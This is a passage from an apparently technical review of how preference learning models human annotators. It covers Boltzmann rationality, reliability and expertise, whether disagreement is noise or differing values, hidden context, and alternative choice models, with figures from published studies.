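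The clearest evidence against treating crowd workers as noisy experts comes from a study of fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 people with master's-level (MFA) training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of short passages in the style of famous authors. A trained writer wrote one passage in each pair, and an AI model wrote the other.

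When the AI models worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained readers preferred the human passage for writing quality about 73% of the time. The general readers preferred the AI passage about 57% of the time. (These percentages are calculated from the paper's odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. The win rates it gives elsewhere imply that each ratio is the square of the odds in a single choice.)

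On any one pair, a lower β moves choices towards 50% but never past it. If the two groups shared the same utilities, an average over many pairs could cross 50% only if the AI passages were far better in a minority of pairs and slightly worse in the rest. It is much more likely that the groups valued different things. A developer who collected thousands of labels from general readers would precisely estimate a preference that the trained readers do not share.

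The general readers also agreed with one another much less than the trained readers did. On writing quality, their kappa (a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. A single β can't represent both this difference in agreement and the difference in what the two groups preferred on average.

The groups differed partly because they noticed different features. Trained readers were less likely to choose a passage that AI-detection software identified as machine-written, and clichés accounted for some of this effect. General readers showed no such aversion. The trained readers had also written the human passages, though none judged their own, so their preference may partly reflect the shared taste of writing programmes.

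Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Reader is the Metric*. They measured 17 features of 1,471 stories and fitted a separate model to the preferences of each of 101 readers. The models for lay readers relied mostly on readability and richness of language, while those for experts gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion. However, the lay readers and the critics judged different collections of stories, which may account for some of the difference between the groups.

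Outside literature, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared three communication experts with a larger group of crowd workers in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Both groups answered 21 questions about how well people had supported each other in 200 conversations. If crowd workers were just noisier experts, they should agree with the experts most on the questions where the experts agree most with each other. The correlation between these two kinds of agreement was only 0.17, compared with 0.67 when a language model took the crowd workers' place. A correlation over 21 questions is imprecise, but the contrast suggests that the crowd workers interpreted some of the questions differently from the experts.

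According to *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowd workers rating summaries did not distinguish between coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, which suggests that they were scoring a general impression. Their agreement with experts on consistency was −0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance. The experts gave mostly high marks while the crowd used more of the scale. That difference alone can push this statistic below zero, so the result doesn't show that the crowd preferred inconsistent summaries. Comparing summaries directly would avoid this problem.

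Experts also disagree with one another for reasons other than carelessness. When Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of their researchers' discussions, they attributed 17% of the disagreements to misreading and 6% to confusing text. Another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 9% from one researcher not knowing about earlier work. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which may reflect the value differences discussed in the next section. An expert with a mistaken expectation will repeat the same error on every related proposal, so the error isn't the random noise that β describes.

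### One person, several levels of skill

One β per person may not be enough, even among people who want the same thing. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) replaces the fixed β in the choice rule with a function β(i, j), which is high for pairs inside the teacher's speciality and low elsewhere.

Suppose the theorist from the first section has a β of 3 when comparing theory papers and 0 when comparing benchmarks, and the true utility gap is 1 in every pair. They pick the better paper about 95% of the time on theory and 50% on benchmarks, or 73% overall. A learner that fits a single β to the overall rate sets it at about 1. It then infers a gap of about 3 between the theory papers, three times the true value, and no gap between the benchmarks.

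In Daniels-Koch and Freedman's model, there may also be no good teacher for a question that compares options from two specialities. For example, neither a theorist nor an engineer may be well placed to compare a proof with a product. The researchers suggest asking teachers to compare options that resemble each other. In their experiments with four simulated teachers and two simple control tasks, sending each question to the teacher with the highest β, instead of a random one, raised the final score from 396 to 756 on balancing a pole and from 259 to 890 on walking. But the algorithm knew each teacher's β for every question, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has this information about real people.

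Most human evidence for specialised skill is indirect. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians judged which of two simulated patients was more realistic in 41 scenarios. One of them, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 pairs as "comparable", mostly in cases outside gastroenterology. The physicians agreed much more on the other 19 scenarios, partly because excluding one physician's ties removes a source of disagreement. Still, the pattern of ties suggests that the gastroenterologist's confidence depended on the topic. Without a tie option, those 22 answers might have been close to guesses.

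Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the same effect in HealthBench and found that doctors did not disagree less on cases within their own speciality. The dataset doesn't record specialities, so the researchers inferred them from the cases each doctor had graded, and they consider the test too weak to rule out a real effect.

The study also found that the doctor's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so doctors differed little in how strict they were. They could still differ in β, because a careful doctor and a careless one could both mark 77% of criteria as met. Most of the variation (82%) came from particular combinations of doctor, answer and criterion, or from chance. Because no doctor graded the same case twice, the data can't separate specialised skill from momentary noise.

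One result suggests that some disagreement comes from unclear or incomplete cases rather than differences in skill. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% of cases with enough information but genuine medical uncertainty, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. A doctor who has to guess what the patient left out will look noisy, so writing better cases might improve the labels more than finding better doctors.

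Reliability also depends on what annotators are rating. Two clinicians in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) scored a tool that advises patients on how urgently they need care. On a six-point scale, they gave identical scores for medical jargon in 90% of cases and for diagnostic accuracy in 25%. Agreeing on jargon took little skill if nearly every answer was free of it. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judging emotional support reached a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user but 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's view. Kumar and colleagues found that their experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice, which is visible in the text, and poorly on whether it showed an understanding of the other person's feelings.

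### Haste, inattention and AI assistance

Crowd workers may also perform badly because of their working conditions. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 workers from the platform Prolific scored 900 chatbot answers, with about five workers scoring each. Despite attention checks, a worker's scores agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance). OpenAI's o3 model agreed more closely with the workers' average (0.58). The researchers suspected that workers lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on each answer.

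Workers who hurry can make errors that more labels don't remove. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. If nobody clicks the links, a thousand workers will make the same mistake, and a learner that treats them as Boltzmann-rational will infer, with growing confidence, that people value answers with broken links.

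Better instructions can help. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset on the safety of chatbot answers, researchers and annotators at first disagreed about what counted as harmless. Replacing an overly simple criterion raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. After two months of training and almost daily discussion, agreement had risen from 60–70% to 88–92%. In the model, this looks like a large increase in β. But the annotators had learned to apply the researchers' criteria, and may not have become better at reporting their own preferences.

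Some crowd workers hand the task to a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers in a small experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. That was a writing task, where a chatbot saves a lot of effort. There is much less evidence about comparison tasks, where a worker who wants to save time can click at random.

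A chatbot's choice might even be closer to an expert's than the worker's own would have been. Kumar and colleagues found that language models matched their experts better than crowd workers did. But the label would then be the chatbot's preference, and a developer who trained on it would be copying an existing model while believing the data came from people. The quality of the labels would also depend on the task. On the *TASTE* benchmark, the best model Baig and colleagues tested matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and most models were near chance.

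### Estimating reliability without an answer key

If β differs between people, a developer needs to find out who is reliable, usually without knowing the correct answers. The standard method comes from Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who applied it in 1979 to several anaesthetists' opinions on whether patients were fit for surgery. It assumes that each item has one correct answer and that, given that answer, annotators make errors independently.

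The method begins with a provisional answer to each item, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each annotator disagrees with those answers, with a separate error rate for each pair of correct and wrong answers. It uses these rates to re-estimate the answers, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

Three annotators are enough to show why this can work. Suppose they answer the same yes-or-no questions and agree at these rates:

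| Pair of annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 74% |
| Ana and Cal | 58% |
| Ben and Cal | 56% |

If each of them is right more than half the time and equally accurate on both kinds of question, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 60% for Cal. A simple majority vote would be right about 88% of the time, which is worse than Ana alone. The best weight for each person's vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is their accuracy. This gives weights of 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4, so Ana's vote should count for more than Ben's and Cal's combined.

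That weight has the same form as β times the gap in the Boltzmann formula, but Dawid and Skene assumed that an annotator's error rates were the same on easy and hard items. In a 2009 paper that Daniels-Koch and Freedman cite, Jacob Whitehill and colleagues added a difficulty for each item. In their model, the chance of a correct label is a logistic function of the annotator's ability multiplied by the item's easiness. This is the Boltzmann formula with easiness in place of the gap. They tested the model on Mechanical Turk workers' judgements of whether smiles in photographs were genuine. It matched expert labels on about 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority vote.

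On crowd data, these methods often find that some workers are close to guessing and others are consistently biased. Panagiotis Ipeirotis and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that a biased worker can still be useful. Someone who always rates websites one category too strictly has a high error rate, but a developer who knows the bias can correct every label. A single β can't represent this kind of bias. These methods aren't guaranteed to improve on majority vote. Yudian Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods on several crowd datasets in 2017 and found that none was best on all of them.

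The independence assumption can fail when workers use the same AI. Suppose that three of five workers paste every question into the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time, and the other two work independently and are right 90% of the time. The three always agree, so the method is likely to treat their shared answer as the truth and rate the two careful workers as unreliable. Similarly, when no correct answer exists, the method rates people as more reliable if they share the majority's taste.

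### Where the simple model works

Treating annotators' differences as noise can work well when most of them are trying to answer the same question. Data from Stiennon and colleagues offer a small check of this. Individual annotators agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and with each other at the same rate. If all comparisons are equally hard and errors are independent, these rates imply that each person is right 83% of the time and that a majority of three annotators should agree with a researcher 78% of the time. If the disagreements come only from toss-ups, combining three labels should leave agreement at 72%. The observed figure was 77%, close to the prediction from independent noise.

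Bai and colleagues found that their largest preference model, trained only to predict crowd workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did. We would expect this if the workers' labels contain the researchers' preferences plus noise, because training averages over many workers and removes some of the noise. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the workers share, so the broken links remain a problem.

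A developer who knows which annotators are unreliable may still do better to keep their labels. When Stiennon and colleagues left out annotators with poor agreement rates, the reward model did not improve, and including low-confidence labels was better than omitting them. A person who is right 60% of the time adds a little information, and a learner given their β can weight it correctly. A developer can estimate β without collecting several labels on every pair. Stiennon and colleagues took 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool and usually collected a single label on the rest. With this arrangement, a developer could measure reliability on the shared questions and apply it to the others, provided that the shared questions cover the same topics.

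## Is disagreement between annotators noise around a shared utility?

Dawid and Skene's method rates annotators by how well they agree with each other, which makes sense only if there is one right answer. The HUB guarantees this by giving all teachers the same utilities. Ordinary reward modelling relies on much the same assumption, because it ignores which annotator gave each label and fits one score to each response.

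### Two explanations of a 60–40 split

Suppose 1,000 people each choose once between two answers about the wine stain, and 600 choose A. This could happen because everyone is unsure and would choose A 60% of the time, or because 600 people would always choose A and 400 would always choose B. The first explanation fits the hidden-utility model, with a β × gap of 0.4. The second contradicts a shared utility, because 400 people would reliably choose the answer with the lower utility.

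One label per person can't distinguish these explanations. Under both, the next person chooses A with probability 60%, so collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that 60% more precise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no statistical test on anonymous single labels can distinguish them better than guessing. The paper also describes a third possibility, in which some people have no preference and click at random because the form makes them choose.

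Asking the same people again does help:

| Explanation | Two different people disagree | One person changes their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A, 80% choose at random | 48% | 40% |

Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between the two columns measures how much people's stable tendencies vary. Asking ten people twice would usually be enough to distinguish the first two rows. If everyone were unsure, the chance that none of the ten changed their answer would be about one in 700. To separate people with no preference from people with a weak one, the form also has to offer a tie as an answer.

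Asking annotators to judge the same pair twice also gives a simple test of a shared utility. If a teacher picks the better option with probability p ≥ ½, two independent answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never more than p. So if annotators share a utility, their average self-agreement rate can't exceed the group's majority share. If the group splits 60–40 on a pair, an average self-agreement rate above 60% would rule out a shared utility, whatever each person's β.

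In the first kidney study, two answers from the same person to the same contested pair matched roughly three times in four. A shared utility could produce this much agreement only if about three quarters of all the answers favoured the same patient, which seems unlikely for pairs that divided opinion. The chatbot retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a self-agreement rate of 68%, but it can't be used to test for a shared utility because each participant judged answers to their own questions, so there is no group to compare them with.

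The test fails if people remember and repeat their first answer. As Saravanan and colleagues point out, a stable difference between people also may not be a difference in values. An annotator who has misread the instructions will give the same unusual answer every time.

### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of disagreement in chatbot labels. It uses the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been public only in aggregated form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four annotators per pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The paper defines a pair as "diverging" if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2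 pairs diverged.

These rates are not evidence against a shared utility. If four annotators each independently picked the better answer 83% of the time, which is about what earlier agreement rates imply, at least one would dissent on 52% of pairs. Evidence for differing utilities has to come from the characteristics of the contested pairs.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten sources in four classes. A pair can have several sources, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

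| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
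| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste or different readings of the prompt influence more than 75% of disagreements. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. In another, the user asked for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and the annotators had to choose between two nonsense poems. It is hard to say what would count as an error in either case.

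That conclusion is plausible, but the method can't establish it. The researchers inferred the reasons from the texts instead of asking the annotators. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). They also examined only contested pairs. Most pairs of chatbot answers differ in length, including many on which annotators agree, so a length difference in a contested pair doesn't show that length caused the disagreement. Unsure annotators would also split over two answers of nearly equal value that happened to differ in length.

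Some disagreements are harder to attribute to uncertainty. On 74 of 500 test pairs from MultiPref and 69 of 576 from HelpSteer2, some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

### How reward models treat contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset. They did this once with the majority label for each pair, as is common, and once with every individual label. The table shows the average probability that the models gave to whichever answer they favoured:

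| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Annotators diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models were about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones. This is expected of models trained on majority labels, because a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote look the same in the training data. But the models trained on every label did hardly any better, even though the Bradley-Terry formula can represent a 60–40 split as a small gap in utility. It seems the network couldn't predict which new pairs would be contested. Even if it had predicted them, it would have given the same small gap to a pair that divided people and a pair that left everyone unsure.

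### Pooling two Boltzmann-rational teachers

When annotators' utilities differ, the learner generally won't recover their average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is because the group as a whole generally doesn't follow the logistic rule, even if each person follows it exactly.

Suppose that two groups of equal size compare A with B. The first group's log odds are +4, so its members choose A 98.2% of the time. The second group's are 0, so its members choose at random. In the pooled labels, A wins

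(98.2% + 50%) / 2 = 74.1%

of the time, which corresponds to log odds of 1.05. The average of the two groups' log odds is 2, which would mean 88%. The logistic curve flattens as the gap widens, so the first group's strong preference counts for less than it would in an average.

With only two options, a single teacher with log odds of 1.05 would still fit the pooled labels perfectly. The misfit appears with a third option. Suppose the first group also prefers B to C with log odds of +4, and so A to C with +8, while the second group remains indifferent. Then A beats B 74.1% of the time, B beats C 74.1% of the time, and A beats C 75.0% of the time. A single logistic teacher that matched the first two figures would choose A over C 89% of the time. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that when no Bradley-Terry model fits, training converges to the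 closest one in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

However, this kind of misfit doesn't show that people want different things. The two groups could share one utility function, with a gap of 1 between neighbouring options, but have β values of 4 and 0. A HUB agent would handle both groups easily because it knows which teacher gave each label, whereas anonymous labels hide differences in reliability as well as taste.

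The misfit can also be tiny. In the example Shirali and colleagues use for their proof, one group values three options at 1, 2 and 3, and the other values them at 1, 2 and 4. By the same calculation, a logistic teacher fitted to the two neighbouring pairs would choose the best option over the worst 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% in the pooled labels. That difference is too small to detect in any realistic dataset. Pooling distorts the labels badly only when the groups' utilities differ greatly.

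Recovering the average utility is a problem even with two options. In another of their examples, 90% of people prefer the second answer by 0.5, while the other 10% find it offensive and prefer the first by 10.5. The second answer wins 56% of comparisons, although the average utility favours the first by 0.6. If everyone had preferred the second answer by 0.24, the labels would look the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably rank options by average utility from anonymous labels. They also show that knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person is enough to estimate how much utility gaps vary between people, and so to approximate the average better.

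Even the average assumes that large log odds reflect strong feelings, when they could equally reflect high reliability.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats differences between annotators as one case of what it calls hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Examples include who the annotator is, which instructions they had, what day it was, and momentary noise in one person's judgement.

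Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university applications and learns from their feedback whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poorer families. Suppose 80% of the students are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while it is worth +10 to the rest. Mentioning the grant is worth +1.2 on average, but 80% of students would rather not see it. A reward model that isn't given the student's income learns to score responses lower when they mention the grant.

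Siththaranjan and colleagues show that in such cases a Bradley-Terry learner ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others, provided it compares all pairs equally often and has unlimited labels. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores candidates by their places in voters' rankings. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the learned order matches the order of average utilities if hidden context adds noise that is independent for each option and has the same distribution for all of them. Random slips could meet this condition, but a taste for brevity could not, because it raises the utilities of all short answers together.

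To detect hidden context, they train reward models that give each answer a range of utilities instead of a single number. In the simplest version, the network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. This is Thurstone's model with a separate noise level for each answer.

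They tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model did not know which question the annotator had been answering. A statistic called r² measures how much of the variation in utility comes from differences between the answers' means, with the remainder put down to hidden context:

| Training labels | r², bell-curve version | r², version with a free-form distribution |
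|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions of the statistic correctly show more hidden context when the two kinds of label are mixed. But they give very different values for the same labels, so 0.89 can't mean that 11% of the variation in helpfulness is due to hidden context. The statistic is useful for comparing datasets, but not for measuring disagreement within one. The test was also fairly easy, because a helpful answer to a dangerous request is often what the other annotators were asked to reject.

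Zhang and colleagues tested models on a harder task, identifying the pairs on which annotators diverged. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one, so guessing would score 50%. Ordinary reward models scored 40% to 49%. A bell-curve model trained on ties and strengths of preference as well as winners scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the whole distribution of HelpSteer2's five-point scores reached 65%. The bell-curve model predicted individual preferences as accurately as the ordinary models.

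Distributional models recover a little information about where people will disagree, but they don't recover the reason. A wide spread may mean that an answer divides people or that everyone finds it hard to judge. The proof by Saravanan and colleagues applies to these models as it does to any others trained on anonymous choices.

### Evidence from identified annotators

Few public datasets let researchers follow one annotator's choices. According to *PEARL* (2026), HH-RLHF doesn't record who gave each label, and PRISM is the only public dataset in which the same identified person scores several answers to one prompt and also describes their preferences in a survey.

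Raj (2026, *PEBS*) used PRISM to measure how far individuals depart from a common reward. He trained one reward model on pooled preferences, then fitted a separate line for each of 1,394 people to convert its reward into that person's scores. Each line's offset reflects whether the person scores everything high or low, and its slope reflects how strongly their scores respond to the shared reward. To avoid overfitting, he pulled each person's line towards the average. Compared with a single line for everyone, these individual lines cut the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale.

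Much of that improvement is unrelated to differing utilities. It came largely from the offsets, which cancel when a person compares two answers, and part of it appeared even when Raj scrambled the rewards. The slopes are more informative. Only one of the 1,394 was negative, so almost everyone tended to score answers higher when the shared model did. This is good evidence for a common component in people's preferences, although pulling the slopes towards a positive average makes negative ones rarer.

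The shared model predicted only 64% of the choices of people it had not seen in training. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports similar figures for Bradley-Terry models tested on individual users in PRISM, 63.3% with a network of 8 billion parameters and 63.4% with one of 70 billion. A larger network apparently doesn't help, which suggests that the answers' text contains little more that predicts what a typical person prefers. The remaining disagreement could be personal taste or noise, and PRISM has too few exact repeats to separate the two. Demographic information is a poor substitute for knowing the person. Of the six characteristics that Raj tested, only gender was clearly related to people's lines, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in their offsets.

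*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey that looked directly for differences in values. It recruited 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The researchers wrote or selected three of the four to express opposite values, such as religious and secular responses to grief, or a balance between them. Within every country, people's average choices ranged widely along both value dimensions studied.

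Part of that range must be noise, because each person's position rests on only about seven choices per dimension. People who picked at random from the three answers would also spread out around the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. However much of the range is noise, the researchers also found a problem with ordinary preference data. When they asked 21 language models to answer the same prompts in English, nearly all the answers expressed secular and individualist values. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model contained none with traditional values, or none that put security before self-expression.

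If a dataset leaves out answers that annotators would disagree about, their utilities will look more alike than they are, and a shared utility may fit the data well for that reason. To address this, researchers built a new dataset by asking a model for four answers with diverse values. It has 233,319 comparisons, and at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 sets of answers.

### Is a shared utility good enough for factual and technical tasks?

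Someone who builds a coding assistant could reply that this matters little to them because everyone wants code that runs, so if two annotators disagree about which program is better, one of them has probably missed a bug.

Some evidence supports the view that disagreement is noise around a shared utility. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on HelpSteer2 in which annotators' judgements of correctness agreed almost perfectly with their judgements of overall quality. If that holds generally, people share a strong preference for correct answers. Errors still contributed to 14% to 24% of contested pairs, but this disagreement may be noise, with some annotators noticing the mistake and others missing it. The summarisation data in the previous section also support this view, since combining three people's votes improved agreement with researchers by about as much as we would expect from independent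 noise.

People's preferences can also be alike on less factual matters. Shirali and colleagues compared political groups' answers to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. On most questions, the Borda count and the average utility gave the same ranking. Shirali and colleagues suggest this is because the groups often answered so similarly that one utility function could have described them all. This is a weak test, however, because grouping people by party hides differences within each party.

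Clear instructions can make a shared utility more realistic, because annotators who want different things can still apply the same written standard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. Writing down in advance what counted as better for each pair helped to avoid this and improved the quality of labels from language models.

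Annotators can disagree about answers to a factual question without disagreeing about the facts. One contested pair in MultiPref contained two explanations of Schrödinger's cat at different technical levels. Both could be accurate, and a physicist and a schoolchild could reasonably prefer different ones. A shared utility is a fair approximation when only one answer is right. When both are right, annotators have to choose by length, format and technical level, where tastes differ most. This will happen more often as models make fewer mistakes.

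## Do richer teacher models and simulated annotators match people better?

The Boltzmann formula misses several things that real annotators do, so some researchers have proposed more detailed models of how people choose. Others have written programs that imitate flawed annotators, so they can test learning algorithms without paying for labels. Both the models and the programs can be wrong about people, so it matters how much human data researchers have tested them against. It also matters whether the people in that data were labelling or doing a task themselves, because a model of how people play a game may not describe how they compare two answers.

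### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann formula treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model given the person's reward still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day.

Their alternative applies the exponential rule to whole policies. A policy fixes how likely the person is to take each action in every situation. The probability that a person has policy π is proportional to exp(βJ(π)), where J(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average. Policies that earn more reward therefore start out more likely, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities after each observed action.

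Suppose there are only two policies, "usually A" and "usually B", and that people follow their usual route nine days in ten. If the model gives "usually A" a starting probability of 12%, the chance of route A is 20% on the first day. After four days of route A, it rises to 90%.

The human test used recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Each model predicted a player's next action from the game so far. The Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The policy model, whose only human data was the game in progress, did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people's games.

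Part of this gain came from predicting "stay", an action that does nothing and made up most of the recorded actions. Even a version of the policy model with no information about the reward appeared to predict well, largely because it kept predicting "stay". When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, that version did badly and the Boltzmann model improved, but the full policy model still predicted better than the Boltzmann model. They had also set β to 10 for both models, because simulated players earned almost nothing at lower values. Fitting β to the real players would have made the Boltzmann model at least as accurate as random guessing, since it guesses at random when β = 0.

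A bigger limitation for preference learning is that the players were taking actions rather than labelling, and everyone knew the goal was to deliver soup. If an annotator picks the longer answer four times in a row, a policy model could learn to predict a fifth, but that prediction wouldn't show whether the annotator has a bad habit or likes long answers. Laidlaw and Dragan expect that modelling people more accurately will make learned rewards more accurate, but they leave testing this to future work.

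### Near-duplicate options

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, change the formula to deal with options that resemble each other. If a path to the left of an obstacle is as good as a path to the right, people should take each half the time. Adding two near copies of the right-hand path makes the Boltzmann model cut the left-hand path's share to a quarter. The LESS model divides each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options on offer, including itself:

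P(option) ∝ exp(R(option)) / (total similarity),

where R is the option's reward. Three almost identical paths then count as roughly one. Similarity falls along a bell curve as two options' features move apart. The width of that curve comes from the options themselves, so the model has no extra parameter to fit to people's choices.

In the experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose a path across a small grid. One group saw one good path on each side of an obstacle. The other group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right. After three exclusions, 77 people remained:

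| Group | Share choosing the left-hand path |
|---|---|
| One good path on each side (40 people) | 47.5% |
| Three good paths on the right (37 people) | 41% |
| Boltzmann prediction for the second group | 23% |
| LESS prediction for the second group | 47.5% |

The first group measures how much people like left compared with right, so the researchers didn't have to assume that participants cared only about path length.

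The observed 41% differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, 41% is 15 of 37 people, compared with the Boltzmann prediction of about nine, and the significance test treats the first group's 47.5% as exact. Allowing for sampling error in both groups, the result is about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The direction is still believable because the "cat" and "feline" example shows the same similarity effect.

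For ordinary pairwise labels, LESS gives the same probabilities as the Boltzmann model, because two options are equally similar to each other and LESS divides both weights by the same number. LESS could make a difference when annotators pick the best of several answers. In the earlier example, three informative answers split the vote, and the logistic rule put a short answer 0.25 points ahead of each. If LESS treated the three as duplicates, it would put each of them 0.85 points ahead of the short one, as pairwise labels would. The participants were choosing a path to take, but they chose from a fixed menu, which is fairly close to choosing among four answers. With text, it would be hard to decide which features make two answers near-duplicates.

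A second study gave mixed results. Twelve people demonstrated household tasks by guiding a robot arm, and the researchers repeated each inference with different random samples of alternative movements. With small samples, LESS was usually more consistent than the Boltzmann model when inferring from one person's demonstration, but less consistent when combining demonstrations from all twelve people. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the study couldn't show which conclusions were right.

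### Choices under risk

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) base their model of human choice on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice. In the 2020 model, people perceive distorted rewards and probabilities. Each extra point of gain counts for less than the one before, losses can count for more than gains, and small probabilities seem larger than they are. People then choose between the distorted values by the usual exponential rule. The model has six parameters, compared with one in the Boltzmann model.

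In one experiment, 50 people decided which of two towers to build with a robot. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most people chose the stable tower. A Boltzmann model that uses average points can't predict this, because it predicts that people will choose the option with the higher average at least half the time. In a survey about driving, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light. Most chose to stop, even when the chance of the light turning red was only 5% and accelerating had the higher average reward. When the average rewards were far apart, though, people chose the better option in 93% of trials.

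The prospect model fitted the choices far better, but this was almost guaranteed, because Kwon and colleagues fitted its six parameters to the share of people choosing each tower and then measured how well it reproduced those same shares. They acknowledge that the extra parameters could overfit when data are scarce. Their significance tests also appear to treat 30 random draws of the model's parameters as the sample, instead of the 50 participants.

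A much simpler change would explain the tower choices. If people value a gain of x points at x raised to some power and don't distort probabilities, any power below about 0.97 makes the stable tower better. Prospect theory with the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 (a power of 0.88 and a probability parameter of 0.61) would have wrongly predicted the unstable tower, because those values make it worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0.

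The result is also consistent with the hidden-utility model itself, which assigns a utility to each option rather than to points. Someone who prefers a guaranteed 20 points has a higher utility for the stable tower. The result contradicts the assumption that the value of a gamble is its average reward. A HUB agent makes that assumption when it averages the relevance of papers at a conference. A cautious student might prefer ICML, where no paper scores below 5, even though ICLR has the higher average.

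In a final experiment, ten people built towers with a real robot and finished faster when the robot used the prospect model to predict which cup they would reach for. But a robot that simply expected people to build the stable tower would have done just as well.

### Moments that count more than others

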